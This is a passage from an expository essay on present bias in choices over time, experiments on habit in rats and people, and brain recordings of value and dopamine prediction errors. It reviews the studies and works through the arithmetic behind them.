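Someone with a β of 0.94 abandons only plans that were barely worth making, while someone with a β of 0.75 also abandons plans whose benefit exceeds the effort by up to a third. A nurse with a β of 0.94 would accept £94 today in place of £100 next week. With a β of 0.82, she would put off an hour's dull work even if it would take up to 73 minutes next week, assuming each minute is equally unpleasant.

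### How soon is "now"?

A β–δ model needs a definition of the present, and many experiments count any same-day payment as immediate. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tested whether this matters. They had 494 people in Nairobi divide money between dates, and paid them through M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money service. Same-day payments arrived as people left the laboratory in one group, and near the close of the business day in the other.

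People discounted later payments by 8–10% relative to money they received at once (β between 0.90 and 0.92), but by less than 1% relative to money they received at the end of the day. A wait of a few hours nearly removed the bias toward immediate payment, which helps explain why careful studies that put a cheque in the subject's mailbox by late afternoon had found so little of it.

The Kenyan data also bear on the objection about borrowing and saving. Most people with savings sometimes took part of the money early, even at interest rates well above any on the credit market. If they had treated the experiment as one more investment, they should have waited for all the money whenever the experiment offered more interest than they could get elsewhere. People who were short of cash did not show more bias.

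The Berkeley subjects also got cash on the spot, yet had a β close to 1 for money. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, the Berkeley and Kenyan subjects moved a similar share of their money towards the present. But the Berkeley subjects usually put all their money on one date, which suggests that a slight preference was enough to shift it. Most of the Kenyan choices split the money between dates, and someone who wants some on both dates needs a stronger bias to make the same shift. An estimate of β therefore depends on how people respond to interest as well as on how much money they move towards the present.

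For work, too, most of the bias fades quickly. Reddinger cites a 2018 experiment by Ned Augenblick in which it diminished within three days. Neither standard formula fits this very well. The β–δ formula doesn't specify how long "now" lasts, and a hyperbola that drops steeply within hours also predicts noticeable changes over the following days.

### Whether the choice will count

Subjects in laboratory experiments usually make many choices between sooner and later rewards, but the experimenter carries out only one. Each choice therefore has only a small chance of affecting what they receive, whereas a nurse who goes home instead of to the gym is certain to get her evening on the sofa.

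In a 1995 study using hypothetical money, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma showed that uncertainty about payment could affect choices between sooner and later rewards. When payment was certain, 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being made, the figures were 39% and 33%, so the present bias almost disappeared. In ordinary life only immediate rewards are certain, so some of the apparent preference for the present may be the same preference for certainty that people show when choosing between gambles.

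Reddinger had online workers decide on a Monday how to divide a job of counting zeros between that Wednesday and the next, then decide again on the first Wednesday. When each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect, as in a standard experiment, the present-bias parameter β was 0.895, where 1 means no present bias. When the Wednesday decision was certain to take effect, β was 0.281.

A β of 0.281 is extraordinarily low. It means the nurse would take on a task with a burden of 7 units now only if it brought her at least 25 units of benefit later. The estimate is also imprecise, because it relies on two choices per person, and values as high as about 0.65 fit the data. Nor does it show that certainty itself has a special effect, since β was already 0.336 in another group whose decisions on both days had a 50% chance of counting. The safer conclusion is that people are more present-biased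 when a decision is more likely to count, so standard experiments may understate present bias. Estimating by how much would require repeating the experiment with more choices or more people.

### Discounting where nothing is delayed

Other evidence suggests that many experiments overstate present bias. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) adapts the method of Oprea's lottery experiments to choices over time. In the ordinary version, a subject says what sum now is as good as, say, $50 in 12 months. In the "mirror" version, she values $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times, and she immediately receives whatever is left. The correct answer is about $31, however patient she is.

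Subjects undervalued the mirrors when the money shrank a few times and overvalued them when it shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. The decline in impatience was 86% as strong in the mirrors as with real delays. Fitting the β–δ formula to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, which researchers would interpret as clear present bias in an ordinary experiment.

Careless answers could produce this pattern, as Simonsohn argued about the lottery mirrors, because the correct answer is near the top of the list after one round of shrinking and near the bottom after 84. That objection matters less here than it did for lotteries, because a curve with this shape is poor evidence that subjects want immediate rewards more, whether they found the arithmetic hard or didn't try.

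Enke and colleagues also have evidence from ordinary choices about delayed money, without mirrors. They asked subjects how sure they were of their answers and repeated some of the questions. When subjects were sure and gave the same answer twice, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as strong as in the other choices. The decline became stronger when the experimenters wrote the dates or sums as arithmetic problems and set a time limit. These choices were mostly hypothetical, but a version with real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results.

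Subjects who were unsure also broke a rule that applies to every discount function. Suppose the nurse says that waiting from today until June reduces a payment's value to 80%, and that waiting from June until December reduces it to 80% again. Waiting from today until December should then reduce it to 64%. People in such experiments typically give a higher figure, perhaps 75%. No discount function, whether exponential, hyperbolic or β–δ, can fit these three answers. The same pattern appeared in the mirrors, so it probably comes from paying too little attention to the length of the delay.

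This undermines any estimate of β that relies on comparing short delays with long ones. The problem is smaller when the delay stays the same and both dates move, for example from "today or in six months" to "in six months or in twelve", because an error about the length of the delay affects both choices equally. When Enke and colleagues moved both dates, people became more patient, by three to four percentage points a year. In the mirrors, the equivalent change had the opposite effect. Errors of this kind therefore can't explain the increase in patience, but the increase was much smaller than the curve as a whole would suggest.

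The results of the work experiments also hold up, since the two dates were a week apart whether subjects chose in advance or on the day. Carelessness is not a good explanation for these results either, because random choices would have moved the average towards 25, the middle of the range, but not below it. The average fell from 26.6 to 24.1. Enke and colleagues leave open whether difficulty distorts choices about work and food in other ways.

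### Maximising reward per minute

The animals in the early studies of hyperbolic discounting usually faced the same choice again and again. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, show that in this setting it can be the best policy. Suppose an animal spends T minutes on other things between opportunities and earns ρ units of food per minute during that time. Taking a reward r that requires t minutes gives it an overall rate of

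(r + ρT)/(t + T).

We can then ask what immediate reward V would give it the same rate. An immediate reward takes no time, so the rate would be (V + ρT)/T. Setting the two equal gives

V = (r − ρt)/(1 + t/T).

The numerator subtracts what the animal could have earned elsewhere during the t minutes. If it earns nothing elsewhere, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes the hyperbola with k = 1/T.

This produces reversals without any conflict between present and future. Let T be 10 minutes and ρ be 0. A reward of 4 after 2 minutes gives a rate of 4/12, or 0.33 per minute, and a reward of 6 after 10 minutes gives 6/20, or 0.30, so the smaller reward is better. If both rewards take 10 minutes longer, the rates are 4/22 and 6/30, or 0.18 and 0.20, so the larger reward is better. The formula also explains why people seem more patient about large rewards. The subtraction ρt is the same for any reward that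 takes t minutes, so it removes a smaller share of a large one.

Actual choices still favour the smaller, sooner reward too often. Sutlief and colleagues attribute this to giving too little weight to T, the time between opportunities. If T is 10 minutes, a reward of 7 after 10 minutes yields 7/20, or 0.35 per minute, which is better than the 4/12, or 0.33 per minute, from a reward of 4 after 2 minutes. An animal that behaves as if T were 5 minutes compares 7/15 (0.47) with 4/7 (0.57) and takes the smaller reward.

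This is a good reason not to treat hyperbolic discounting as proof that an animal is irrational, or even that it lacks a single quantity to maximise. But the argument applies best when waiting for one reward prevents the animal from pursuing others. A person who chooses $55 next month can keep earning in the meantime. The model doesn't explain the Berkeley results either, because the tasks, dates and final payment were the same when subjects planned the work as when they later reduced it. People may have learned a rule for short waits and applied it to long ones, but that would need separate evidence.

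### How much conflict is left

The evidence for a real conflict between present and future is strongest where people plan work or food and then change the plan at the last moment. For work, the usual estimates imply that people give later effort or benefits 10–20% less weight than they did when planning. For money, the bias is small and can disappear if payment comes a few hours later. Much of the steep hyperbolic curve in older studies probably arose because participants found the questions difficult. The average estimates come from mild temptations, such as avoiding two minutes of copying, so they are weak evidence of how strongly alcohol or cigarettes tempt people.

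A constant discount factor is therefore a reasonable approximation for many choices about money, but not for unpleasant work that is due now. Adding one β for each person would not fix this, because the Berkeley subjects' present bias for money barely predicted their present bias for work. Cerrone et al. (2026) warn that some methods of measuring present bias assume the two are the same. If the nurse resembles those subjects, her habit of dropping gym sessions at the last minute gives little reason to expect her to spend her house fund early too.

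## Experiments on habit in animals and people

Unlike the subjects who divided money or dull work between dates, the nurse at the ward sink doesn't have to think about each choice. She may wash her hands because it prevents infection, or only because she has done so at that sink thousands of times. On an ordinary shift nobody could tell which, because she would wash her hands either way. Psychologists separate the two explanations by changing the result of an action and watching whether the action changes too.

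### Devaluation and degradation

In the outcome-devaluation test, a researcher trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, she makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats them. Then she returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses. She withholds pellets during this test so that the rat can't learn from new ones that pressing now brings something unpleasant. If the rat presses less anyway, it must know that pressing produces pellets and take into account that it no longer wants them.

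Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, showed that rats work less for a food they have come to dislike. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether they pressed or not. Rats made averse to the food they worked for pressed less than rats made averse to the free food, so the illness used to create the aversion could not by itself explain the drop. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats stopped making this adjustment after long practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they were averse to the food, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. This persistence became the standard laboratory definition of a habit.

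The effect of overtraining is less dependable than textbooks suggest, even in rats. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, and Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, cite several more recent rodent studies that had trouble reproducing the overtraining effect. A rat may also keep pressing because it hasn't learned that pellets are less attractive on a full stomach, rather than out of habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, confirmed that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their pressing unless they have already eaten the pellets when they weren't very hungry.

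The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as before but breaks its connection with the lever. Researchers measure the connection as

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

If food arrives in 60% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, ΔP is 0.6. If it starts to arrive in 60% of the other seconds too, ΔP is 0 and pressing earns the rat no extra food. If it arrives in 90% of the other seconds, ΔP is −0.3 and pressing reduces the amount of food the rat gets. A goal-directed rat should then stop pressing, while a rat with a habit should carry on. The degradation and devaluation tests don't measure quite the same thing. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, point out that some kinds of brain damage make rats insensitive to degradation but leave them sensitive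 to devaluation.

### Habits as stored values

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions from experience of reward, offers two ways to decide whether to press. A "model-based" learner, or planner, keeps a model of what leads to what and uses it to calculate the value of each action when it has to choose. If a press always yields a pellet and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 1. If pellets become worthless, the planner immediately values pressing at 0.

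A "model-free" learner has no map. It stores a number Q for each action in each situation, and after taking the action it moves Q part of the way towards the reward r that followed:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. When one action leads to another, r also includes the discounted value stored for the next step. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for every press, 22 presses raise Q from 0 to about 0.90. Q changes only when the rat presses and experiences what follows, so if the rat then learns in its home cage that the pellets make it ill, Q stays at 0.90 and the rat still presses.

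*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that animals have both kinds of learner and rely on whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, the planner is less uncertain because one new fact about the food changes its estimate for every action that leads to food. After long practice, the stored values are also accurate, but planning several steps ahead is still prone to error, so the stored values take control, as they seem to in overtrained rats.

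Nathaniel Daw and colleagues later designed the two-step task to separate these learners in people. In a popular version, the player picks one of two spaceships. The red ship flies to planet A 70% of the time and to planet B the other 30%, and the blue ship does the reverse. Each planet sometimes yields treasure, with odds that drift over time. Suppose the player takes the red ship, lands on B, the less likely planet, and finds treasure. A model-free learner raises the value of the red ship and takes it again. A planner raises its estimate of B, which favors the blue ship because it goes there more often. If the planner puts the chance of treasure at 0.8 on B and 0.4 on A, the blue ship is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the red ship 0.52.

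In the original experiment, published in 2011, people's choices showed both patterns. But Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people given fuller instructions behaved almost entirely like planners, so some of the apparent model-free learning was probably confusion about the rules. Model-free learning in this task is also a doubtful measure of habit. Claire Gillan and colleagues found in 2015 that people who planned more in the task were less likely to persist after devaluation, but their degree of model-free learning was unrelated to persistence. In an exploratory analysis, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* even linked model-free learning with goal-directed behaviour.

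### Habits as repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, went back to an older idea, that a situation can trigger an action without any estimate of what the action will bring. In their model each action has a habit strength H, which rises whenever the animal takes that action:

H ← H + α(1 − H).

Each action that was available but not chosen loses the same fraction α of its strength. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) describes this as learning from the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one, and proposes that some dopamine neurons signal that difference.

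With α = 0.1, H goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and after 22 repetitions it is 1 − 0.9²², or about 0.90. This matches the stored value Q above only because every press there earned a reward of 1. The two numbers part as soon as the rewards change:

| Experience | Stored value Q | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|
| 22 presses, each earning 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, then 22 presses earning nothing | 0.09 | 0.99 |
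| 22 presses that never earned anything | 0 | 0.90 |

Habit cannot produce the early presses, so in this model the planner does. Repeating the planner's choices builds the habit, until the action no longer needs the planner's support. We can treat the pull towards each action as a weighted average, w × (planner's value) + (1 − w) × H, where H is habit strength. Suppose the pellets are now worthless, so that the planner values pressing at 0 and resting at 0.2, while H is 0.90 for pressing and 0 for resting. With w = 0.5, pressing scores 0.45 and resting 0.10, so the rat presses. With w = 0.9, pressing scores 0.09 and resting 0.18, so the rat rests, although its habit is just as strong.

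In the model, w falls as habits get stronger and rises with the strength of the connection between action and outcome. This explains why, in experiments, rats stay sensitive to devaluation for longer and form habits later when every tenth press brings food than when food becomes available about once every ten seconds. Pressing faster brings more food on the first schedule but hardly any more on the second.

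Of the two accounts, only the value-free one abandons reward maximisation altogether. In the other, stored values are estimates of long-run reward. They may be out of date, as they are just after devaluation, but each unrewarded press makes them more accurate. A model-free learner still maximises reward, though it learns slowly, and in a stable environment it can end up choosing as well as a planner if it keeps trying all its options. In the value-free account, reward doesn't appear in the rule for H, so an action gets stronger every time the animal repeats it, even if the action is useless. We could still write down a reward function that includes a bonus for familiar actions, but the bonus would have to depend on what the animal did before, so the reward would not be Markovian. It would also describe the habit without giving the animal any reason for it.

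The devaluation test can't distinguish between these accounts, because both predict that a well-trained animal will keep pressing. Studies that separate the effects of repetition and reward provide better evidence. Nebe and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that people were more likely to choose an option they had chosen often before, regardless of the reward it had brought, though reward had a larger effect. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports a similar bias in people who chose sequences of actions. Repetition therefore seems to have its own effect on choice, which adds to the effect of reward rather than replacing it.

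Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, raise an objection based on an experiment with rats that had learned two sequences of actions. The single actions were insensitive to devaluation and degradation, as habits should be. Yet the rats performed a whole sequence less often when its outcome had lost value or no longer depended on it. This is hard to explain with a value-free account of the sequences, and fits better with the view that a goal determines whether to start and habit supplies the movements. The nurse may turn on the tap, take soap and scrub without thought, but begin only because she is about to touch a patient.

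### Three days of practice

The main evidence that practice turns people's goal-directed actions into habits came from one small experiment. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for M&Ms and corn chips, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing as much as before.

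de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce habits by overtraining, and all five failed. In one, students in Cambridge pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the signal that still mattered, and the longer practice made no significant difference. A version with loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal gave much the same result, as did a game in which a "stock market crash" made some coins worthless.

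The other two attempts copied Tricomi's experiment, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. In New York, the one-day group averaged 1,897 presses in training and the three-day group averaged 8,642. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on and slightly more for the other. De Wit and colleagues tested 64 people, having calculated from the size of Tricomi's effect that 16 would probably be enough to detect it.

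Two other groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce the effect of longer practice. Gera's group put people in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had, in case the stress of being scanned had encouraged habits.

Molinero and colleagues used contingency degradation instead, in three experiments whose analyses they preregistered. Students saw a geometric figure for two minutes at a time and could press a key once a second. In training, pressing had a 60% chance of earning coins and not pressing earned nothing. Over three days, students practiced about four times as much with one figure as with another. In the test, not pressing had a 90% chance of earning coins, so each press lowered the chance of coins. The table gives the share of seconds in which students pressed.

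| Experiment | End result of training | Test, less practised figure | Test, more practised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (50 students) | 88–90% | 36% | 38% |
| Second (57 students) | 88–92% | 63% | 62% |
| Third (147 students) | 91% | 38% | 40% |

Extra practice made almost no difference. Many students kept pressing, especially in the second experiment, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced the coins. Their pressing was goal-directed, but based on a mistake about the rules.

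The results are better evidence against strong value-free habits in this task than against habits that consist of stored values. Coins kept arriving, so a model-free learner who sometimes held back could discover that this paid better and update the stored values, whereas a value-free habit would weaken only through the holding back itself.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes one recent success, in which longer training on a phone game that people played in daily life made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who practised and won the most, were more likely to remain goal-directed, which is hard to explain if repetition alone makes a habit.

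### Was the food really worthless?

In the experiments by Pool's and Gera's groups, most people didn't adjust their pressing much after eating their fill, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both groups suggested that one day of training on the task was enough to form a habit, so further practice had no effect.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that these people still wanted the food. They did not have to eat it on the spot, and someone full of M&Ms now may want some tomorrow. Some participants may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or pressed because they were bored.

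To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned real money. They trained 107 students for one or three days, then told them that one of the two would now cost them money. Again, longer practice didn't produce more habitual pressing. This time, though, a cluster analysis classed 71 students as clearly adjusting to the change, and most of the others adjusted somewhat. The share who clearly adjusted was 56% after one day and 77% after three. If one day had been enough to form strong habits, more practice should not have made people more flexible.

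They also found that students who rated the devalued picture lower relative to the other changed their behaviour more (a correlation of 0.32). Reanalysing the data from Pool's and Gera's groups gave correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence, although a rating is a crude measure of what someone wants, which would weaken the correlation. The statistical method also wrongly labelled some students in the new data insensitive. They had pressed so little in training that their behaviour could hardly change, so the method counted them as insensitive even though they had not pressed for the devalued picture at all.

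Changing from food to money altered the strength of the devaluation, but it may also have prompted people to think, because they were warned about losses. But Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of experiment, in which a cue associated with a reward makes people work for that reward. Weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill, didn't affect this tendency, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it.

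### Half a second to respond

Robert Hardwick and colleagues found that giving people too little time to think reveals the effects of practice more reliably. Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and everyone learned the new rule.

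In the test, people had to press a key exactly on the last of a series of tones. The experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare by varying how long before that tone the symbol appeared. With 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, the heavily practised group pressed the old key more often than the other group, but with more than 600 milliseconds the groups didn't differ. Four days of practice had left a tendency to press the old key, which people could suppress only if they had slightly longer to prepare.

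Rafei and colleagues put both methods under the same time pressure to test whether devaluation experiments had failed only because they gave people plenty of time. Online participants guided a character called Sam, who contacted four organisations by phone or bicycle and was rewarded with pictures of faces or landscapes. After each participant had completed 1,440 training trials over six days, 29 of them learned that Sam was bored with one kind of picture and that they should stop responding to the organisations that led to it. The other 28 learned that two organisations now wanted the opposite form of contact.

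For the people with swapped responses, the result resembled Hardwick's. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right 89% of the time for the unchanged organisations but only 64% for the changed ones. With over a second, most of this gap disappeared. Time mattered much less in the devaluation group. With the least time, people responded about 62 percentage points more often for the picture Sam still liked than for the one Sam was bored with, and with the most time the difference was 68 points. Even when rushed, they rarely made the old response, partly because they tended not to respond at all.

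Time pressure, then, doesn't make the devaluation test detect habits. This may be partly because people have to hold back a movement in that test, whereas in remapping they have to replace one movement with another. Yue Du and Adrian Haith found in 2025 that practice affects the choice of a movement more readily than the decision to move. They found habitual failures to hold back only with associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

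Another reason people keep taking an action after its result loses value is that they forget what the action leads to. When Rafei and colleagues asked which picture each organisation led to, people got 93% right on the first day but only 79% just before the test. Those who remembered less tended to distinguish less between the two pictures.

The remapping result may not be evidence of habit, because people may take longer to recall a new rule than an old one even if the old one isn't a habit. Rafei and colleagues had no lightly trained group for comparison. Hardwick's study handles this better because it compared a group trained for 4,000 trials with one trained for 40, and both had to recall a new rule.

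### Why habits are hard to catch

A person who keeps responding after devaluation may have a habit, but she may also still want the result, have forgotten what the action produces, or believe that it still works. If she stops, she may have no habit, or she may be overriding a strong one, like the rat that relied mostly on planning. The test measures the balance between habit and planning, and people in a quiet laboratory with clear instructions probably rely heavily on planning.

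People with obsessive-compulsive disorder persist more than others in several of these tests, and researchers had often taken this as a sign of excessive habit. Since more practice doesn't reliably increase persistence, de Wit and colleagues think weaker goal-directed control is a more likely explanation.

These results don't show that people lack habits, because a few thousand key presses over three days, in a room the subject will never visit again, are a poor substitute for years of using the same sink. Molinero and colleagues doubt that a few more weeks would help, because earlier work found that extending training from days to weeks did little to increase habitual responses. But even weeks are short compared with a working life, and Du and Haith's success with letters and numbers suggests that very old associations may behave differently.

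The failures do count against a stronger claim, that practice alone soon leaves people unable to respond to what they currently want. Most people adjust when they know that a result has lost its value and have a second or so to act on it. Habit is therefore a weak reason to reject a utility function for choices such as which job to take, but a better one for quick actions that people perform while thinking about something else. If the hospital swapped the soap and sanitiser dispensers, the nurse would probably press the wrong one for a while when she was in a hurry, and a utility function fitted to those presses would wrongly imply that she preferred sanitiser.

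## Brain recordings: one measure of value or several

When the nurse presses a dispenser, an observer can't tell whether she weighed her options or acted out of habit. Brain recordings might help, if neuroscientists can find the quantities that the rival theories describe. A brain that chose by utility would need a signal that tracks the value of any option, so that a snack, a sum of money and an hour's rest all register on one scale. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain with models from economics, call this scale a common currency.

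### The case for a common currency

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts while recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just behind the eyes. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. A neuron that codes value should then respond equally when the monkey chooses two drops of grape and when it chooses six of apple. Some neurons did track the value of the chosen juice in this way, regardless of where the juice was shown on the screen.

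Brain scans of people gave a similar result. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people as they made real decisions about buying snacks, trinkets and monetary gambles. In one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies close to the orbitofrontal cortex, activity rose with the value a person put on an item in all three categories.

These are correlations, and the brain might not use the signals to choose. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) tested this by passing electric current through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. A weak current during an offer made the monkeys choose as though that offer had become more valuable, and a strong current made their choices more erratic. This is good evidence that the area helps monkeys choose between juices. However, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning,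 not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) concluded that in rats the same area sends information about expected reward to other brain areas, which use it to learn which action to take.

### Value signals in many places

Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, point out that value signals appear all over the brain, even in the primary visual cortex. If one area held the common currency, we might expect to find them mainly there. These areas are unlikely to be repeating one calculation, because their signals differ in detail and many of the areas have other functions. Some may only be adjusting those functions to what is at stake, as when a visual neuron responds more strongly to a target that brings a larger reward. The brain may also contain several systems that each evaluate options in their own way.

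Differences in timing and in the effects of damage fit this last possibility. In monkeys and rats, value signals appeared in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, before they appeared in the frontal areas. Rats seem to need the ventral striatum whenever they compare values, but the orbitofrontal cortex only when the kind of food matters. If two systems ranked the nurse's options differently, something would have to determine which ranking guided the choice. Stott and Redish ask whether such conflicts cause framing effects and loss aversion, but leave the question open.

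A brain could also keep separate values and combine them when it needs to. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which an animal learns one value for food, another for water and so on, and weights them by its current needs. Suppose one lever scores 1 for food and 0 for water, and another scores 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for food and 0.2 for water, the first lever wins by 0.80 to 0.34. When the animal becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the second wins by 0.76 to 0.20. A researcher would find a single total for each lever at any one moment, but the weights behind it would change with the animal's needs.

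### Does the brain compute value at all?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain routinely computes economic value. By value they mean a number given to each option on its own, before it is compared with others, on one scale for all goods. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they have to, but argue that recordings have not shown that the brain uses them to choose.

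One problem is that researchers estimate value from choices, so anything else that affects choice, such as attention, will also correlate with value. Another is that many "value" neurons respond to an option differently depending on the alternative. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz published recordings in 1999 in which a neuron responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal results from a comparison and so can't be what the brain compares. But a neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and it might rescale its responses to suit the rewards available that day. If it used the same scale for both options in a pair, the brain would still have to compare the options.

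Neurons may also seem to code value when their firing depends only on which option is offered. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. If an experiment uses three juices and a neuron's firing rates for them are ranked at random, two of the six possible rankings rise or fall steadily with value, so a third of such neurons would appear to track it.

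Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose an animal has four levers that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It presses a lever more often after the result is better than expected and less often after it is worse. It may end up always pressing the third lever, so that its tendencies to press the four levers are 0, 0, 1 and 0. This earns the most juice possible, but the tendencies don't show how much each lever gives, because the fourth lever is as good as the third and has the same tendency as the worst.

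A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn like this. Participants learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair. They had learned to favour it in its original pair, and the preference carried over. People who stored values relative to each pair would make the same mistake, so the result doesn't prove that participants stored no values, but it does count against a single scale for both pairs.

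### What would tell them apart

Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. Suppose a monkey knows that each of two pictures means 0.1 ml of juice and that a third means 0.2 ml. The experimenter then shows the first two together for the first time. Neurons that code value should respond to the pair as they do to the third picture, while neurons that only recognise pictures would not be expected to. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

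Passing the test would not quite establish a common currency, because a neuron that responded only to the volume of juice would also pass. A more demanding test would use a new combination of goods, such as apple juice and water. If the monkey is indifferent between that combination and a certain amount of grape juice, the neurons should respond alike to both. The experimenter would have to measure the combination's value directly, because two goods together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

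Hayden and Niv also suggest changing people's choices without changing the goods, for example by repeatedly drawing attention to one snack. Activity in the supposed value areas does change in such experiments, which they take as a sign that the areas follow preference rather than worth. An economist who defines value by choice would answer that the snack has become more valuable. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this difficulty, because nobody can measure value independently of behaviour. The addition test is more useful because it checks a prediction about combinations the animal has never seen.

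People's choices might still fit a utility function even if neurons failed every such test. Milton Friedman's example was a billiards player whose shots fit the laws of geometry even though he has never studied them.

### Learning from surprise

Evidence that the brain uses something like value is stronger for learning than for choice. The model-free learner from the experiments on habit changes its stored value by a fraction of r − Q, the gap between the reward it got and the reward it expected. When rewards take time to arrive, this gap becomes

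δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where V is the total discounted reward that the animal expects from a situation. Neuroscientists call δ the reward prediction error.

Suppose a rat hears a tone at unpredictable times and then gets a pellet worth 1, with γ = 0.9 per step. At first the rat expects nothing, so the pellet produces an error of 1. Once the rat has learned that the pellet follows the tone, V is 1 during the tone and 0 before it. The start of the tone now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the pellet produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the pellet doesn't come, the error is −1.

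In the 1990s Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains behave much like this. They fire in a burst after an unexpected reward, but once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the reward, they respond to the signal instead. They fall quiet when an expected reward fails to arrive. *Heads for learning, tails for memory* also cites causal evidence from experiments in which animals learned to associate a sight or sound with reward when researchers artificially activated their dopamine neurons during it. Neuroscientists still dispute how well the theory explains learning as a whole. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* supports the theory with evidence about the brain's wiring, finding that stimulating certain cells in the striatum makes dopamine neurons respond roughly as γV(next) − V(now).

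The formula has only one discount factor, γ. If every dopamine neuron sent the same error to the whole brain, as neuroscientists long assumed, all the values an animal learned would have the same γ.

### Short and long horizons

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that the discount factor varies across the striatum. They measured dopamine release in rats with a fluorescent sensor. In one experiment, five rats learned that three tones meant a sugar pellet was likely after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. All the regions responded more to tones that signaled an earlier pellet. But in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part, even the 0.6-second tone produced a much smaller response than an unexpected pellet did, while in the ventral striatum the response to that tone was only slightly smaller.

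The regions also differed in how much reward history their dopamine reflected. In a task where the chance of reward shifted without warning between 10% and 90%, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum depended on the most recent rewards, while dopamine in the ventral striatum reflected a longer history. The dorsomedial striatum fell between them on both measures. This fits the regions' apparent roles, in which the dorsolateral part helps control quick movements that need immediate feedback and the ventral part helps animals keep working for later rewards.

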